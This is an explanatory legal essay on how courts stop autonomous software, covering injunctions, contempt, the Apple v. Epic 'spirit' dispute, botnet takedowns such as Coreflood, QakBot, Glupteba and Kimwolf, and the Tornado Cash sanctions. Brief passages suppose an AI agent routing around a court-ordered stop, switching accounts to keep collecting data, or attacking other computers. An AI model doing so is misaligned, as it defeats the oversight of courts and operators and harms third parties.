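# How courts enforce orders against autonomous software: botnets, smart contracts and AI agents

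## How a court order reaches software

Autonomous software is a program that keeps acting without a person approving each step. The term covers botnets (networks of hijacked computers), smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain), and AI agents that browse, buy or run code on someone's behalf. Since 2011 courts have issued orders meant to stop or change all three kinds. A court cannot enforce an order against the program itself. A program is not a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or some other body that can sue and be sued, and a judge cannot jail it or deter it with a fine. The court can instead order a person to change or stop the program, or take control of something the program needs to run.

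A court order can reach a piece of software only if the software has a control point, which is a place where some person or firm can stop, change or inspect it. A control point may be a server, a domain name (an internet address such as example.com), a cryptographic key or a payment account.

### Kinds of software and their control points

A botnet is a network of infected computers that take commands from an attacker, usually without their owners' knowledge. In the simplest design, each computer regularly fetches instructions from a command server, so whoever controls that server controls the network. Some botnets have no central server, and the infected computers pass commands to one another.

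A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep in step. It runs as written whenever someone calls it, and it need not be a contract in the legal sense. Switching off one computer does not stop it, because the others hold the same program. Developers therefore often build in an upgrade key, a cryptographic key whose holders can change the contract. Several people may share the key, so that a change needs, for example, signatures from any three of five holders. A contract that nobody can change or switch off is called immutable. Some groups, often without registering a company, run their contracts through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which holders of a digital token vote on changes.

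An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and sets the task. The model provider, often a different firm, trains the underlying AI model and serves it over the internet. The agent may run on a third firm's servers and log in to accounts at a fourth. If the model has open weights, meaning its files are published for download, the operator can run a private copy without a provider.

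| Kind of software | Control points |
|---|---|
| Botnet | Command servers, the domain names that lead to them, hosting firms, the infected machines |
| Smart contract | Holders of any upgrade key, the website through which most people use it, issuers of the tokens it holds |
| Immutable contract | Only its surroundings: websites, token issuers, exchanges where users cash out |
| Upgrade key | The people who hold it or a share of it, and the devices on which they sign |
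| DAO | Large token holders, whoever carries out the votes, signatories on its funds |
| AI agent | Operator, model provider, hosting firm, the accounts and payment methods it uses |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt running machinery, treats this division of control as the main difficulty. A stop at one point may leave an agent running elsewhere, and a capable agent may route around the stop. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. The missing element was mostly the technical means of stopping for agentic systems, and mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms. A court can supply the authority but not the technical means. The classifications are models' judgments about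 what could have happened, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

### Orders against persons and orders against things

An order *in personam* ("against the person") commands someone over whom the court has jurisdiction, or legal authority. A person usually comes under a court's jurisdiction by living in its territory, doing business there or aiming harmful conduct at it. An action *in rem* ("against the thing") settles rights in a piece of property, so the court needs jurisdiction over the property but not over its owner.

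Domain names show why the second route is useful. US trademark law allows a trademark owner to sue an infringing domain name directly when the person who registered it cannot be found or is outside the court's jurisdiction. The owner files in the district of the registry, the company that keeps the master list of names. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is based in Virginia, so a federal court there can order the transfer of a .com name even if its holder has never been to the United States. Although the order is against the name, someone at Verisign still has to change the record, but Verisign is a reputable company with no reason to resist.

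A court can hold only persons in contempt, either to punish disobedience or to force compliance. Civil contempt aims to force compliance through a fine that grows each day or jail until the person obeys, and it can also compensate the other side. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance with a fixed penalty and requires most of the protections of a criminal trial.

A person who cannot comply with an order has a defense to civil contempt, as the US Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Rylander* (1983). A court therefore cannot jail a programmer to make him change an immutable smart contract if he kept no key to it, though he may still owe damages or face prosecution for publishing it. Courts generally reject the defense when someone made compliance impossible in order to avoid obeying, for instance by destroying a key after learning of the order.

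If a judgment requires a specific act and the party fails to perform it, Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a US federal court appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. The act then has the same legal effect as if the party had done it. This works well for signing over a deed but much less well for transferring assets on a blockchain, because the network accepts a transaction only with a valid signature and the appointee doesn't have the key needed to produce one.

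### What Rule 65 requires, and whom it binds

Rule 65 governs injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. According to the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction must give its reasons, state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail. The judge may not describe the acts by referring to the complaint or another document. Under this rule, an order to disconnect a server at a stated address would be much easier to defend than an order to "stop the malicious program".

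Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only the parties to the case, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds them only if they have actual notice of the order, but formal delivery is unnecessary. "Agents" here means people or companies that legally act for a party, so the term does not cover an AI agent merely because it is called one.

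The words about active concert cover people who knowingly help a party break the order. In a 2014 case against the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd, the court had barred the group from attacking whaling ships or coming within 500 yards of them on the open sea. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) recounts that the defendants then moved assets and ownership to a technically separate entity that carried on the same campaign. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld a finding of contempt. An operator who received an injunction and then gave a server or an upgrade key to a friend abroad would be doing something very similar.

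A court order is harder to enforce against a company that only continues to provide an ordinary service. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a couple who had won an injunction against two people for defaming them online asked the court to enforce it against the operator of a website that still carried the posts. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit refused because the operator had done nothing to help the defendants after the injunction, and inaction did not amount to active concert. By the same reasoning, an injunction against a customer does not automatically require a hosting firm to disconnect the customer's program.

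### Reaching companies outside the case

Lawyers can also sue such a firm if they have a legal claim against it, or send it a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. A subpoena may reveal who pays for a server, but it does not switch the server off. In criminal investigations, a judge can issue a warrant if investigators show probable cause. The warrant can let the government seize a server or compel an email provider to hand over a customer's messages. Some warrants now also let investigators search infected computers remotely, which is most useful against botnets.

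The broadest tool in US federal law is the All Writs Act of 1789. It allows courts to issue "all writs", or formal written orders, "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the act to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded dialed numbers in a gambling investigation. The Court reasoned that the company was not too far removed from the matter, that helping did not burden it unreasonably, and that the FBI could not carry out the surveillance without the company's help.

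In 2016, Apple disputed how far that reasoning extended. A federal magistrate judge in California had ordered it to help the FBI open an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature, the order required Apple to write and sign a version without this protection so that the FBI could try every passcode. The government relied on *New York Telephone* and argued that the work was a small burden for so large a company. Apple replied that the act had never extended to making a private company create a product that weakened its own security.

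On February 29, 2016, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered giving the government that power but had not done so. The California dispute never reached a decision because the FBI got into the phone with outside help in late March, and the government dropped its demand. Courts have not settled whether they can make an outsider build something new. Asking a hosting firm to disconnect a server resembles the 1977 case, since hosting firms do this routinely. Asking a model provider to retrain a model so that it refuses certain tasks would look much more like the demand on Apple.

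### Defendants who cannot be found, and emergency orders

A lawsuit normally begins with service, the formal delivery of the court papers to the defendant, but hackers rarely leave an address. Under *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Constitution requires a method reasonably calculated under all the circumstances to inform the people concerned, so a plaintiff does not always have to prove that they read the papers. For defendants outside the United States, Rule 4 lets a judge approve any method that no international agreement prohibits. In 2002, the Ninth Circuit accepted email service on an offshore gambling business that preferred to communicate that way. A court later allowed service on a DAO through the help chatbot on its website.

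If a defendant ignores the lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, which decides the case without hearing from the defendant. Such a judgment seldom frightens an anonymous attacker, so it is useful mainly because the plaintiff can show it to registries, token issuers and other companies that obey courts.

An operator who gets advance warning can move the program or the money, so Rule 65(b) allows a court to issue a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction, without notifying the other side. The applicant must present sworn facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm, and the lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge may extend it by the same length of time for good cause. The defendant can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice. A private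 applicant, unlike the federal government, must also put up security to cover losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A preliminary injunction, which can last until trial, always requires notice.

### Apple v. Epic and the "spirit" of an order

An order's specific terms give fair warning to the people who must obey it, but also show them what conduct it doesn't cover. The Supreme Court is now considering how far contempt can extend to such conduct. The case is a dispute between Apple and Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over payments in phone apps. The ruling will apply to any injunction in a US federal court, including one against the operator of a program that can change its methods overnight.

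In 2021 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred Apple from prohibiting app developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead customers to other ways of paying. The injunction did not mention commissions. When it took effect in January 2024, Apple permitted such links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made within seven days of a click, instead of its usual 30 percent. Developers would lose money by using a link, because processing a payment elsewhere cost them more than the 3 percent they saved. Apple also limited links to plain text and showed users a warning screen. On April 30, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt, banned any commission on purchases outside an app and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt.

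The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on December 11, 2025, although it conceded that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all". Relying on its Sea Shepherd decision, it held that a party can be in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit. It reasoned that if courts read orders too literally, defendants would find loopholes and plaintiffs would have to keep returning to court to close them. Rule 65(d) did not prevent this reading, because it governs what an injunction must contain, not how a judge later interprets it. The court did reverse the total ban on commissions as too broad for a civil contempt sanction and sent that part back to the district court.

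Apple argues that four other appeals courts require a breach of the order's clear text for contempt. In its most striking example, a judge blocked a federal moratorium on offshore drilling and the Interior Department issued a new one that the judge considered the same in scope and substance, but the Fifth Circuit found no contempt. The split is less clear than Apple suggests, because the Ninth Circuit took its "spirit" language from a 1942 decision of the Second Circuit, one of the four courts on Apple's list. Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports Epic's response that Apple deliberately circumvented the injunction and that Apple's proposed standard would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". The federal government supports neither side, but it too rejects "spirit" as the test, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026).

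Suppose a court orders an operator to stop its program from collecting data through one named account, and the next day the program collects the same data through another. On Apple's view the plaintiff must seek a new order, perhaps many times, but on the Ninth Circuit's view the operator may already be in contempt. The Ninth Circuit's view is easiest to apply when a person chose the workaround, as Apple's executives did, and the Ninth Circuit gave weight to the evidence of their bad faith. It is harder to apply if an AI agent switched accounts without instructions. The Ninth Circuit defines civil contempt as a failure to take all reasonable steps within one's power to comply, so the parties would then argue about what the operator could have done to prevent the switch.

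On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can hold a party in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit when the injunction does not mention the conduct, or whether the order must clearly and unambiguously forbid it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). It declined to review Apple's separate complaint that the injunction protects developers who never sued. Justice Elena Kagan refused on August 13 to pause the lower-court proceedings, and the justices will hear argument on January 11, 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Until they rule, the "spirit" standard remains the law in federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

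## Botnets: the Coreflood and Glupteba orders

Botnet operators are usually anonymous, and many live in countries that do not enforce American judgments. Microsoft, Google and the US government have sued them anyway to obtain orders that registries, hosting firms and the FBI can act on.

Microsoft's suit of February 2010 over Waledac, a botnet that sent spam from hundreds of thousands of infected computers, became the model for private plaintiffs. Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants ("John Does") in a federal court in Virginia and filed under seal so the operators had no warning. The judge issued a temporary restraining order under which Verisign, which was not a defendant, disabled 277 domain names that infected computers used to find their instructions. Microsoft then sent the court papers to the contact details in the domain registrations, many of them in China, and posted them on a website.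 Nobody defended the case, and Microsoft later won ownership of the names by default judgment.

The order cut the operators off from the machines but left the malware in place, so anyone who regained control of the network could have used those computers again. A year later the government asked a court for permission to act against the malware itself.

### Coreflood

Coreflood was a program that stole banking passwords and other data from Windows computers. The Register (2011) reported that it had infected more than 2 million machines since 2002. In eleven months from March 2009, Coreflood took about 190 gigabytes of data from more than 413,000 users.

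Federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 John Does on April 11, 2011, and obtained authority to seize 29 domain names, according to security journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2011). Federal law lets the government sue for an injunction against continuing fraud or illegal interception of communications, so the judge could act before prosecutors had identified or arrested the defendants.

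On April 12, agents seized five command servers under search warrants and the domain names under a seizure warrant, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The restraining order went further, letting the government replace the operators' servers with substitutes and use them to send infected computers a command to stop running Coreflood.

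Coreflood's operators had built in a command to shut the program down remotely. When an infected computer contacted its usual domain name, it reached the government's server, which sent the command, and Coreflood exited. The program started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, so the server had to resend the command each time. *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (Virus Bulletin, 2011) attributes the success partly to the botnet's age. Many newer botnets accepted a command only if it carried proof that it came from the operators, but Coreflood did not check.

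This made Coreflood an unusually easy program for a court to stop. The Connecticut order resembled an appointment under Rule 70, since officials did what the defendants would not do, but they needed no cryptographic key. Later that month, the judge replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction that barred the defendants from using Coreflood for fraud or interception. The injunction also authorized the FBI and the US Marshals Service to enforce that ban through a substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size of International Botnet*.

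The government served the defendants by email on April 13, at the last address it had for each, and sent the summonses the same way two days later. It also sent courier packages, except where it knew the postal address was false, and posted the documents on the websites of the FBI's New Haven office and the US Attorney. It cited news coverage, including a report on the *Moscow Times* website, as a reason to think the defendants knew about the case. None of the defendants appeared in court. The government then argued that its sworn statements were enough to justify the injunction because nobody had disputed them.

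#### What the stop command achieved

The substitute servers received no content from the infected computers. This protected the victims' data, but it also prevented the government from identifying each computer or saying how many there were. The government instead counted "beacons", the contacts that infected computers made with the servers each day. A computer restarted three times could produce three or more beacons, and one that stayed off produced none.

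Between April 13 and April 22, daily beacons fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad. The order confined the stop command to computers in the United States, so something else must have reduced infections elsewhere. The government plausibly attributed the foreign decline to the operators' loss of their servers, which ended the regular updates that had kept Coreflood ahead of antivirus software. Antivirus companies could then release signatures that recognized the latest versions.

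Seizing the servers and domains therefore probably caused most of the botnet's decline, while the stop command prevented further theft in the meantime. The difference between the two percentages is only weak evidence that the command had a larger effect, because the FBI had also warned far more victims in the United States than abroad. The last day's figures may also slightly overstate the operation's success, because the count ended on Good Friday, when many office computers stay off.

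One hospital network found that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected. Because Coreflood was no longer running on them, the network's staff could investigate and repair the damage without also having to stop data loss from thousands of machines. The FBI identified other victims from public records of internet addresses, including about 17 state and local agencies, three airports, five banks and about 30 colleges. For the remaining victims, the FBI gave the addresses to internet providers and asked them to pass on a notice.

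To remove Coreflood rather than just stop it, the government offered identified victims a consent form and planned to send an "uninstall" command only to the computers of those who signed. It told the judge that it did not need her permission for this because the owners had consented. According to a later filing, about 19,000 computers belonging to some two dozen organizations were cleaned this way.

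Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized even the stop command, telling *Wired* that nobody could be sure what it would do on so many strangers' computers, some of which might be doing important work. No serious damage came to light. The government went on to use substitute servers against GameOver Zeus and Dridex, two other botnets that stole banking details. A U.S. Department of Justice memorandum on Avalanche, a hosting network for malware, later cited the Coreflood, GameOver Zeus and Dridex cases as precedents.

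### Removing malware without the owner's consent

Until 2016, a federal magistrate judge could generally issue search warrants only for property in the judge's own district. A botnet may have machines in all 94 federal districts, and the Justice Department argued that investigators should not have to request the same warrant 94 times. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 1, 2016, lets a judge in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred authorize investigators to remotely search computers anywhere in the country and seize or copy their data. The amendment applies if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or in hacking investigations where the damaged computers are in five or more districts, as they are with most botnets.

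The FBI used the new power against Kelihos, another spam botnet, in April 2017. The government again set up substitute servers, and this time the U.S. Department of Justice also applied for an order to record the addressing information of every machine that contacted them. That information shows which computers made contact but not the content of their messages, and investigators could use it to work out whom to warn.

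QakBot gave criminals access to company networks, where they often installed ransomware. In August 2023 the FBI announced that it had gained access to the botnet's infrastructure and found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which instructed the infected computers to download a file the FBI had written, which uninstalled QakBot and cut them off from the botnet. Officials had replaced the encryption key on an important layer of QakBot's command servers, so the operators could no longer reach those servers. The FBI got around the protection that Coreflood had lacked only because it already had access to QakBot's infrastructure.

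PlugX was a spying tool that hackers working for the Chinese government had used for years. The French security company Sekoia had taken over the internet address that one version contacted, and found that PlugX contained a command to delete itself. French police used the command outside the United States, and in August 2024 the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants to use it on computers in the United States. Each warrant lasted at most two weeks, and an infected computer could receive the command only when it was online, so agents had to keep applying for new warrants. By the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025, they had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

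In both operations the government removed malware from computers without their owners' consent and, in most cases, without their knowledge. Critics had foreseen this when the courts proposed amending Rule 41. Senator Ron Wyden argued that a single judge could approve the hacking of thousands or even millions of computers, most of them belonging to crime victims. Google, which later brought the Glupteba case, also objected. The owners cannot contest the warrant beforehand, and a faulty command could damage a machine that the government knows nothing about. Another problem is that Rule 41 covers searching, seizing and copying but does not mention deleting.

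The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed only which judge could hear an application, and that investigators still had to show probable cause and describe what they wanted to search. It said the QakBot operation touched only what the criminals had installed and did not read or alter the owners' information. The FBI tested the PlugX command before using it and found that it did not affect legitimate functions or collect content. Agents notified owners afterwards through their internet providers. Asking 200,000 people for signed consent, as the FBI had done with the Coreflood victims, would also have left most of the machines infected.

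The reply is strongest on spying, since a command that deletes one known program tells the government very little about the computer's owner. It is weaker on legal authority. Officials treat malware as an instrument of crime that a warrant lets them seize, and they treat deleting it as a way of seizing it. That reading is reasonable, but few people have had a reason to contest it, because the owners mostly benefited and the hackers did not come to court. A harder case would be a program that the owner had installed on purpose, such as an AI agent that had begun attacking other computers. The owner would have good reason to object, since deleting the agent could destroy work the owner wanted to keep.

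QakBot's operators continued after losing their network. Microsoft reported new phishing emails carrying QakBot in December 2023, less than four months after the takedown. In May 2025 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov, a Moscow man they described as the group's leader, and alleged that he had switched to other ways of breaking into companies after the takedown.

### Glupteba

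Google sued the alleged operators of Glupteba in New York on December 2, 2021. The botnet had infected about one million Windows devices, according to SecurityWeek, a trade publication. Its operators stole personal information, mined cryptocurrency on the infected computers and sold access to them for disguising the origin of internet traffic. Google named two Russian software engineers, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, and 15 unidentified "Doe" defendants. Its claims included racketeering, computer fraud and trademark infringement.

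*Opinion and Order* (Cote, 2022), the ruling in which Judge Denise Cote later sanctioned the defendants, explains why Glupteba was harder to disable than an ordinary botnet. Most malware contains the fixed address of its command server, so taking that server offline disables the network. Glupteba also contained instructions for finding a new server. An infected computer looked up the transactions of particular Bitcoin accounts. The operators put the encrypted address of a replacement server in the space that a Bitcoin transaction has for a short piece of arbitrary data, and the malware decrypted it with a key it already carried.

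No registry or hosting firm can delete a Bitcoin transaction, so if the operators lost every server they had, they could rent others and reconnect with the infected computers by making one small payment. But only someone with an account's private key can make a transaction from it, so if Google had the keys, it could direct the infected computers to its own server.

The court issued a temporary restraining order on December 7, 2021. It barred the defendants from continuing the scheme and allowed Google to ask companies that provided services to Glupteba's domains and internet addresses to make "reasonable best efforts" to disrupt the botnet. The judge also approved service by mail, email, text message or through ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names. Google used those methods and WhatsApp. On December 16, after no one appeared to object, the court converted the order into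 a preliminary injunction.

Google and the companies it contacted took the command servers offline, and Google later reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78 percent. But Google told the court that the operators had set up new servers. It cited this when the defendants claimed not to have heard about the lawsuit until late January 2022. Google argued that they would have noticed the original servers going offline because they had signed up for their Google accounts through some of them.

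#### The defendants come to court

Unlike the operators of Waledac and Coreflood, Starovikov and Filippov hired a lawyer, Igor Litvak, who asked the judge to set aside the default the clerk had entered against them. She thought at least one of Google's messages had probably reached them, but she granted the request in April 2022 so that they could contest their role in the botnet. Both men had said in signed statements that they worked for Valtron, a company Google accused of running many of the criminal schemes.

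They then produced very little. They named seven colleagues without giving surnames and said that Valtron had their laptops. When Google tried to question the defendants under oath, Litvak said that they had no international passports and could travel only within Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In July they disclosed that they no longer worked for Valtron, and later that it had fired them at the end of 2021, before they signed the statements. Meanwhile they had asked for access to the computers used in Google's investigation. The judge suspected that they wanted to learn how to get around Google's measures against the malware.

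Google dropped its claim for damages and asked only for an injunction, but the defendants refused to agree to one. On September 8 Litvak said his clients would hand over the private keys to Glupteba's Bitcoin accounts if Google paid each of them $1 million, plus $110,000 in legal fees, and agreed not to report them to law enforcement. Google refused, called the offer extortion and reported it to the authorities. A week later the defendants told Google in writing that they did not have the keys, which belonged to Valtron's chief executive.

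On November 15, 2022, Judge Cote found that the two men had set out to mislead the court and to profit from the case. She entered a default judgment against them and ordered them and Litvak to pay Google's legal costs since March 14. Her reasoning about the keys, which is useful well beyond botnets, was that a party must hand over what it has "the practical ability" to obtain, even if someone else physically holds it. If the defendants could get the keys from Valtron, they had a duty to do so, and if they could not, they should not have offered to sell them. She stood by the sanctions in *Google LLC v. Dmitry Starovikov, et al* (Cote, 2022), finding that none of the defendants' new explanations undermined them. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* covers the permanent injunction against the two men that accompanied the judgment.

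Google wrote in *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* that it had known from the start that the operators might litigate from Russia with no intention of obeying the court. The sanctions could hurt the operators' lawyer in Brooklyn, but they put much less pressure on the operators themselves and did not get them to hand over the keys.

By then the botnet was already growing again. In December 2022 the security firm Nozomi Networks traced Glupteba's Bitcoin transactions and found a new campaign that had begun in June, during the lawsuit. The operators had also made far more use of command servers hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals a computer's location. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found Glupteba spreading again in late 2023, in a version that could hide in the code a computer runs before Windows starts. The 2021 order had therefore disrupted the botnet for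 perhaps half a year. This helped the people whose computers the botnet stopped exploiting, but Google also had to keep fighting it by technical means.

### The March 2026 seizures

On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department moved against four botnets that ran mostly on internet-connected devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with more traffic than it can handle, and rented them to other criminals. The department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) counts more than 3 million infected devices worldwide, including hundreds of thousands in the United States. Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. Some of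 the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record.

Investigators from the Defense Department, whose networks were among the targets, used seizure warrants to take US-registered domain names, virtual servers and other infrastructure. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators at the same time. The department aimed to cut the botnets' communications, and its announcement does not mention removing malware from the devices. The devices presumably stayed infected unless their owners reset, updated or threw them away.

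Repeating the Coreflood stop command against Kimwolf would have been difficult. Kimwolf's devices check a digital signature before carrying out a command, according to Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators*, so a substitute server without the operators' signing key could not have stopped them. The FBI had solved a similar problem with QakBot by gaining access to its infrastructure, but there is no public evidence that investigators obtained Kimwolf's key.

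On May 20, Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. He has not been convicted. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that investigators connected him to the botnet through internet addresses, account details, transaction records and messages obtained from companies by legal process. These ordinary demands for records were probably as important here as the seizures, since they can lead to a person whom a court can punish.

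#### Whether the botnets came back

Other botnets were ready to take over any devices that the four networks lost. Some had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices before the seizures, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). On March 18, the day before the announcement, researchers at Nokia reported a new botnet that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and was deleting competing malware from them. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) describes that discovery. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its title fits what happened earlier, when Aisuru itself expanded after police disrupted another botnet, RapperBot, in August 2025.

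Network companies can also act without a court. Over four months, Lumen, a large internet carrier, blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers that the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets used, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. In March, the botnets were still large enough to need a police operation in three countries.

Later efforts against botnets have had mixed results. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported that law enforcement had reduced the number of DDoS attacks by September 2026, but that the remaining attacks had become more intense. The FBI removed the Moobot botnet from routers in 2024 under a court's authority. But Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, described an exposed server that held the botnet's source code and records of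 active attacks more than two years later.

Kimwolf is the most important case because its developers had prepared for seizures. Its command domains were taken down at least three times in December 2025, according to the Chinese security firm XLab (TechRadar, *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*). The developers responded by moving to the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of names on the Ethereum blockchain. Whoever holds the key to a name can change the address it leads to, and no registry can take the name away.

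*Kimwolf v7*, an analysis by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes how a later version of the Kimwolf malware finds its command server. The malware contains the addresses of five public services that read data from Ethereum. It tries them in random order until one returns the record for a name the operators chose, which leads to the server. If the lookup fails, the malware contacts a backup address on Tor. This resembles Glupteba's use of Bitcoin, except that Kimwolf's operators update the name's record instead of publishing a new transaction from a known account for the malware to find.

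CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported in August 2026 that the botnet was running this code months after the seizures. But Unit 42 found the new version on February 3, more than six weeks before the operation, so the discovery is weak evidence of a comeback. It shows that Kimwolf could survive losing domains, but not how many devices it controlled afterwards. CyberScoop also noted that different people might have made the new version.

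CyberScoop's conclusion that there was no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize holds for the Ethereum name, but not for everything else the botnet depends on. Identifiable organizations run the five public services and could refuse to look up that name, although the botnet's operators could switch to other services. Two samples also used a sixth service, which Unit 42 suspects the operators run themselves. It has a .com address, which an American court can reach through Verisign. The command servers are harder to reach. Unit 42 traced 22 related machines to a single network in Saint Petersburg.

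The keys may be the best remaining way to take control of Kimwolf. Ontario police seized several devices from Butler's home on the day of the March operation. If one of them held the key to the Ethereum name, investigators could direct Kimwolf's infected devices to their own server, but they would still need the separate signing key to order those infected devices to stop.

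## Tornado Cash: sanctions on a program nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. Police who want to take over Kimwolf can search for its keys, but Tornado Cash's makers gave up the keys to its main contracts in 2020, so nobody can change those contracts, including the people who wrote them. The US Treasury put the program on its sanctions list anyway in August 2022, and people have argued in court ever since about who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

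### How the mixer works

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns a person's wallet address can follow their payments. A mixer hides the trail by pooling many people's money and paying it out to new addresses. Early mixers had an operator who held the money and could steal it or show the police the records. Tornado Cash, which Roman Storm, Roman Semenov, Alexey Pertsev and others launched in 2019, does the same job with smart contracts.

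Each contract, or pool, accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, Ethereum's currency. To use the 1-ether pool, a person first generates a random secret, called a note, on their own computer. They send the pool 1 ether and an irreversibly scrambled version of the note, which the pool adds to a public list. Days or months later they send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that they know the secret behind some entry on the list without revealing which one. If the proof is valid, the pool pays 1 ether to any address they choose. It also records a code derived from the note so that nobody can use the note twice.

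The fixed sizes matter because an observer could otherwise easily match a deposit of 1.37 ether with a withdrawal of 1.37 ether. Privacy also depends on how many people use the pool. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of a pool in which 1,000 addresses have each deposited 1 ether. An observer then has one chance in a thousand of guessing who made a particular withdrawal. If only one person has used the pool, the observer knows who made it. A government can therefore weaken the program by driving its users away, without changing any code.

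Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and a new address has no ether to pay it. Sending it some from an old address would reveal the link the user wanted to hide. Most users therefore rely on a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and deducts that cost plus a charge. Relayers never hold the user's money. They can join an official registry by locking up TORN, a token that the developers created. The registry usually collects a fee from them, which goes to TORN holders who have locked their tokens to vote. The registry fee became the Treasury's best evidence that somebody earned money from the mixer.

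At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people contributed random data to the cryptography behind the proofs, so that nobody could forge a withdrawal unless all of them colluded. The developers then gave up their power over the pools, which made at least twenty contracts immutable, according to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the main appeals court ruling on the program. They later set up a DAO in which TORN holders can vote on new projects and some optional features but cannot change the pools.

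### What the Treasury's listing covered

The Treasury could act without a judge. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this power by adding names to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. People in the United States who hold a listed party's property must then freeze and report it, and Americans may not deal with that party without a license. OFAC can fine people who did not know they were breaking the rules, and deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

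An injunction against Storm would have bound him and anyone who knowingly helped him break it. A sanctions listing binds every person and company in the United States at once, without a lawsuit or service of papers, so it could reach web hosts, exchanges and the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks.

OFAC listed Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. But that was roughly the total of all funds that had passed through the mixer, including lawful deposits, and the analytics firm Elliptic could trace only about $1.5 billion to crime. The Treasury had firmer figures for particular thefts. More than $455 million came from a hack by the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean state, and at least $7.8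 million came from a theft six days before the listing. The Treasury also said Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls", which assumed that someone could impose them.

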